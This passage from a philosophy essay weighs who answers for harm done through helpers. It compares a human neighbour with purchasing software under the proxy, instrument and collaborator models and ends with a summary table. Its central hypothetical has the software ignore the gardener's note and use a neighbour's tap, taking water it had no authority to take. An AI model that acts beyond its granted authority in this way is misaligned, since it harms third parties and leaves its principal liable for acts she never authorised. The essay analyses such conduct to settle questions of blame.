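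*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) develops this into an account of who is responsible for what. It divides a proxy action into two events, the principal authorising the proxy and the proxy then carrying out the act. Authorising somebody passes on a power that the principal already has, so someone who doesn't own a house can't authorise an estate agent to sell it. Likewise, nobody has the power to authorise a murder, so a man who orders one doesn't kill by proxy, though he may still be guilty in other ways.

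Garcia-Godinez separates blame from compensation. The principal and the proxy normally share the blame, because both intentionally took part, though either may have an excuse, such as ignorance that wasn't their fault. If a seller and her estate agent both knowingly hide a serious defect in a house they sell, we can blame them both. Compensation depends on whether the proxy stayed within the power the principal granted. If a spokesperson makes an announcement exactly as the company authorised it, and it causes losses, the company owes compensation to those who suffered them. If she ignores her instructions, the announcement is hers, and she owes compensation to the company. The company may still be liable for failing to supervise her.

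Garcia-Godinez holds that a proxy must be an autonomous agent who accepts the role, and that a dog therefore can't be one. Ludwig also defines proxies as agents who accept their roles, but he notes that people can assign some other roles without the holder's agreement. Prisoners of war, for example, have a role with its own rules whether they accept it or not. People could perhaps impose a role on software in this way, but that alone wouldn't make it a proxy under either definition.

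A functionalist might say that software can accept a role by being disposed to act as the role requires, because the role requires it. If the gardener's software tells every shop whom it is buying for, stays within its budget, and stops placing orders when she withdraws its authority, it does at least a large part of what we expect from a person who has accepted the job. But Garcia-Godinez's proxy also accepts an obligation and the risk of having to pay for mistakes. Software has no money of its own and, as far as anyone knows, nothing that it would mind losing. If it exceeds its authority, his rule makes it the debtor, but it can't pay. The proxy model therefore leaves responsibility unsettled in the cases where we most need to know who is responsible.

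People can have software buy things for them without treating it as a proxy. Ludwig counts a royal seal among the objects with an accepted function, and that function doesn't depend on the seal's consent. When a vending machine drops a packet of crisps, the company that owns it has made a sale. Likewise, an order from the software can count as the gardener's if she and the shop both treat orders through that account as hers. But people decide which documents to seal and what to load into a vending machine, whereas the software can choose what to order. If it orders forty timers for one tap, it is much less clear that the shop should treat the order as hers without checking.

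### An older dispute

Oimann and Tollon argue that the debate about responsibility gaps repeats an older one. Before Peter Strawson's paper "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), philosophers commonly assumed that abilities such as control over one's actions make a person responsible, and that we should hold people responsible only if they already are. On a common reading, Strawson argued the reverse, that our practices of holding one another responsible, including reactions such as resentment, determine who is responsible.

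Sparrow relies on the view that responsibility comes before our practices of holding people responsible. He looks for a person with enough control and knowledge to be responsible and doesn't find one. Johannes Himmelreich shares that view but denies that there is a gap, because a commander who can't control the harm an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of it. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from our practices and deny that there is a gap because those practices can adapt to new machines. Oimann and Tollon found no one who starts from our practices and believes in the gap. They conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology.

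This explains why Sparrow and Tigard seem to talk past each other, but the conclusion goes too far. Sparrow and Himmelreich agree about what makes someone responsible but disagree about the commander, because they disagree about what kind of control is enough. How much of that control she has depends partly on how the weapon works. Starting from our practices doesn't easily settle the matter either. Oimann and Tollon cite a growing number of studies in which people attribute responsibility to machines, as the participants in the hospital triage experiment did with Astra. Anyone who thinks our reactions determine who is responsible has to explain why these reactions are mistaken or accept that we should sometimes blame robots.

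Himmelreich's point about risk is also the most useful one for the gardener. Although she can't control which tap the software will choose, she can limit the harm it could do by deciding what it can access.

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, reject the search for a responsible individual. Their example is Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively. His family can take part in a trial of a wristband that senses stress. His therapists, his parents and the engineers each understand and control only part of what happens. Kropp and Renner say that the people and machines in such a network have "co-agency", and that responsibility arises from the relations between them. This describes Noah's situation well, and it could help a clinic decide what its staff and suppliers need to tell one another. But if the wristband gave a false signal and made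 Noah worse, his parents would want to know whom to ring, and they couldn't learn that from Kropp and Renner's account.

### The tap by the side gate

The gardener's two helpers can make the same mistake. In one version, she leaves her neighbour 200 dollars, permission to pay someone, and a note saying which tap is hers. He forgets the note, pays his daughter to do the watering, and tells her to use the tap by the side gate, which belongs to the woman next door. In the other version, the software hires the student and sends her to the same tap, despite the message in the gardener's email about whose it is. Both times the flowers live, and the woman next door gets a water bill 60 dollars higher than usual.

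The neighbour could be a collaborator. If he and the gardener had talked the job over, and each intended that they would look after the bed together through August, they could meet Bratman's conditions. His choice of tap didn't fit her plans, since she would never have taken the water, but he had meant it to fit. The mistake was his whether they shared the project or he was only doing her a favour.

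He couldn't easily be her instrument, because he understood the request, could have refused it, and can explain himself to the woman next door. Treating him like a police dog would excuse him from something he can answer for. It would be different if the gardener had moved the note to make him use the wrong tap.

The gardener gave him, as her proxy, the power to pay someone with her money. So when he hired his daughter, it was the gardener who hired her, and the wages come out of the 200 dollars. But the gardener had no right to the water next door, so she could not give him a right to it. By Garcia-Godinez's rule, taking the water was outside his power, and he bears the cost.

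Bratman's first condition for collaboration requires the software to have intended that it and the gardener save the flowers together, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it did. The software could hire the student in her name, as long as the student and the gardener both treat a message from that account as an offer from her. But if it is her proxy, it is the party that exceeded its power, and it can't pay 60 dollars.

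The instrument model gives better answers here. The gardener answers for how she used the software. She gave it her email and her card but never told it to leave the neighbours' property alone, which would have taken one sentence. The developers answer for how they built and tested it. If it often uses things without checking who owns them, they should have found that out before selling it. If the mistake was very rare and she and the developers had taken reasonable care, Köhler would say nobody is to blame.

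| Helper and model | Who did what | Who answers for the water | Fact that would decide whether the model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour as collaborator | He and the gardener saved the bed together, and he chose the tap | He does, for the tap | Whether each intended that they do it together and meant their plans to mesh |
| Neighbour as instrument | The gardener used him to get the bed watered | The gardener | Whether he was unable to understand what he was doing, or she had tricked him |
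| Neighbour as proxy | Through him, the gardener hired his daughter; he took the water | He does, because she could not authorise it | Whether she gave him power to hire and he accepted it |
| Software as collaborator | It and the gardener saved the bed together, and it chose the tap | The gardener or the developers, depending on who was supervising | Whether it would support her part of the work, and stop if she gave up the project |
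| Software as instrument | The gardener used it to get the bed watered, and it chose the tap | The gardener for how she used it, the developers for how they made it | Whether it has only the goal she gave it and can't answer for its choices |
| Software as proxy | Through it, the gardener hired the student; it took the water | The software, which can't pay | Whether it can accept a role that carries obligations |

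The bill is easier to settle than the blame. The gardener's flowers got the water, so even if she did nothing wrong, she has a good reason to pay the woman next door for it. She can then ask her neighbour for the 60 dollars, which fits Garcia-Godinez's view that a proxy who exceeds his power owes compensation to the principal. She can't ask the software for the money, but she can ask its developers. Whether they owe it to her depends on what they knew about how the software handles other people's taps.
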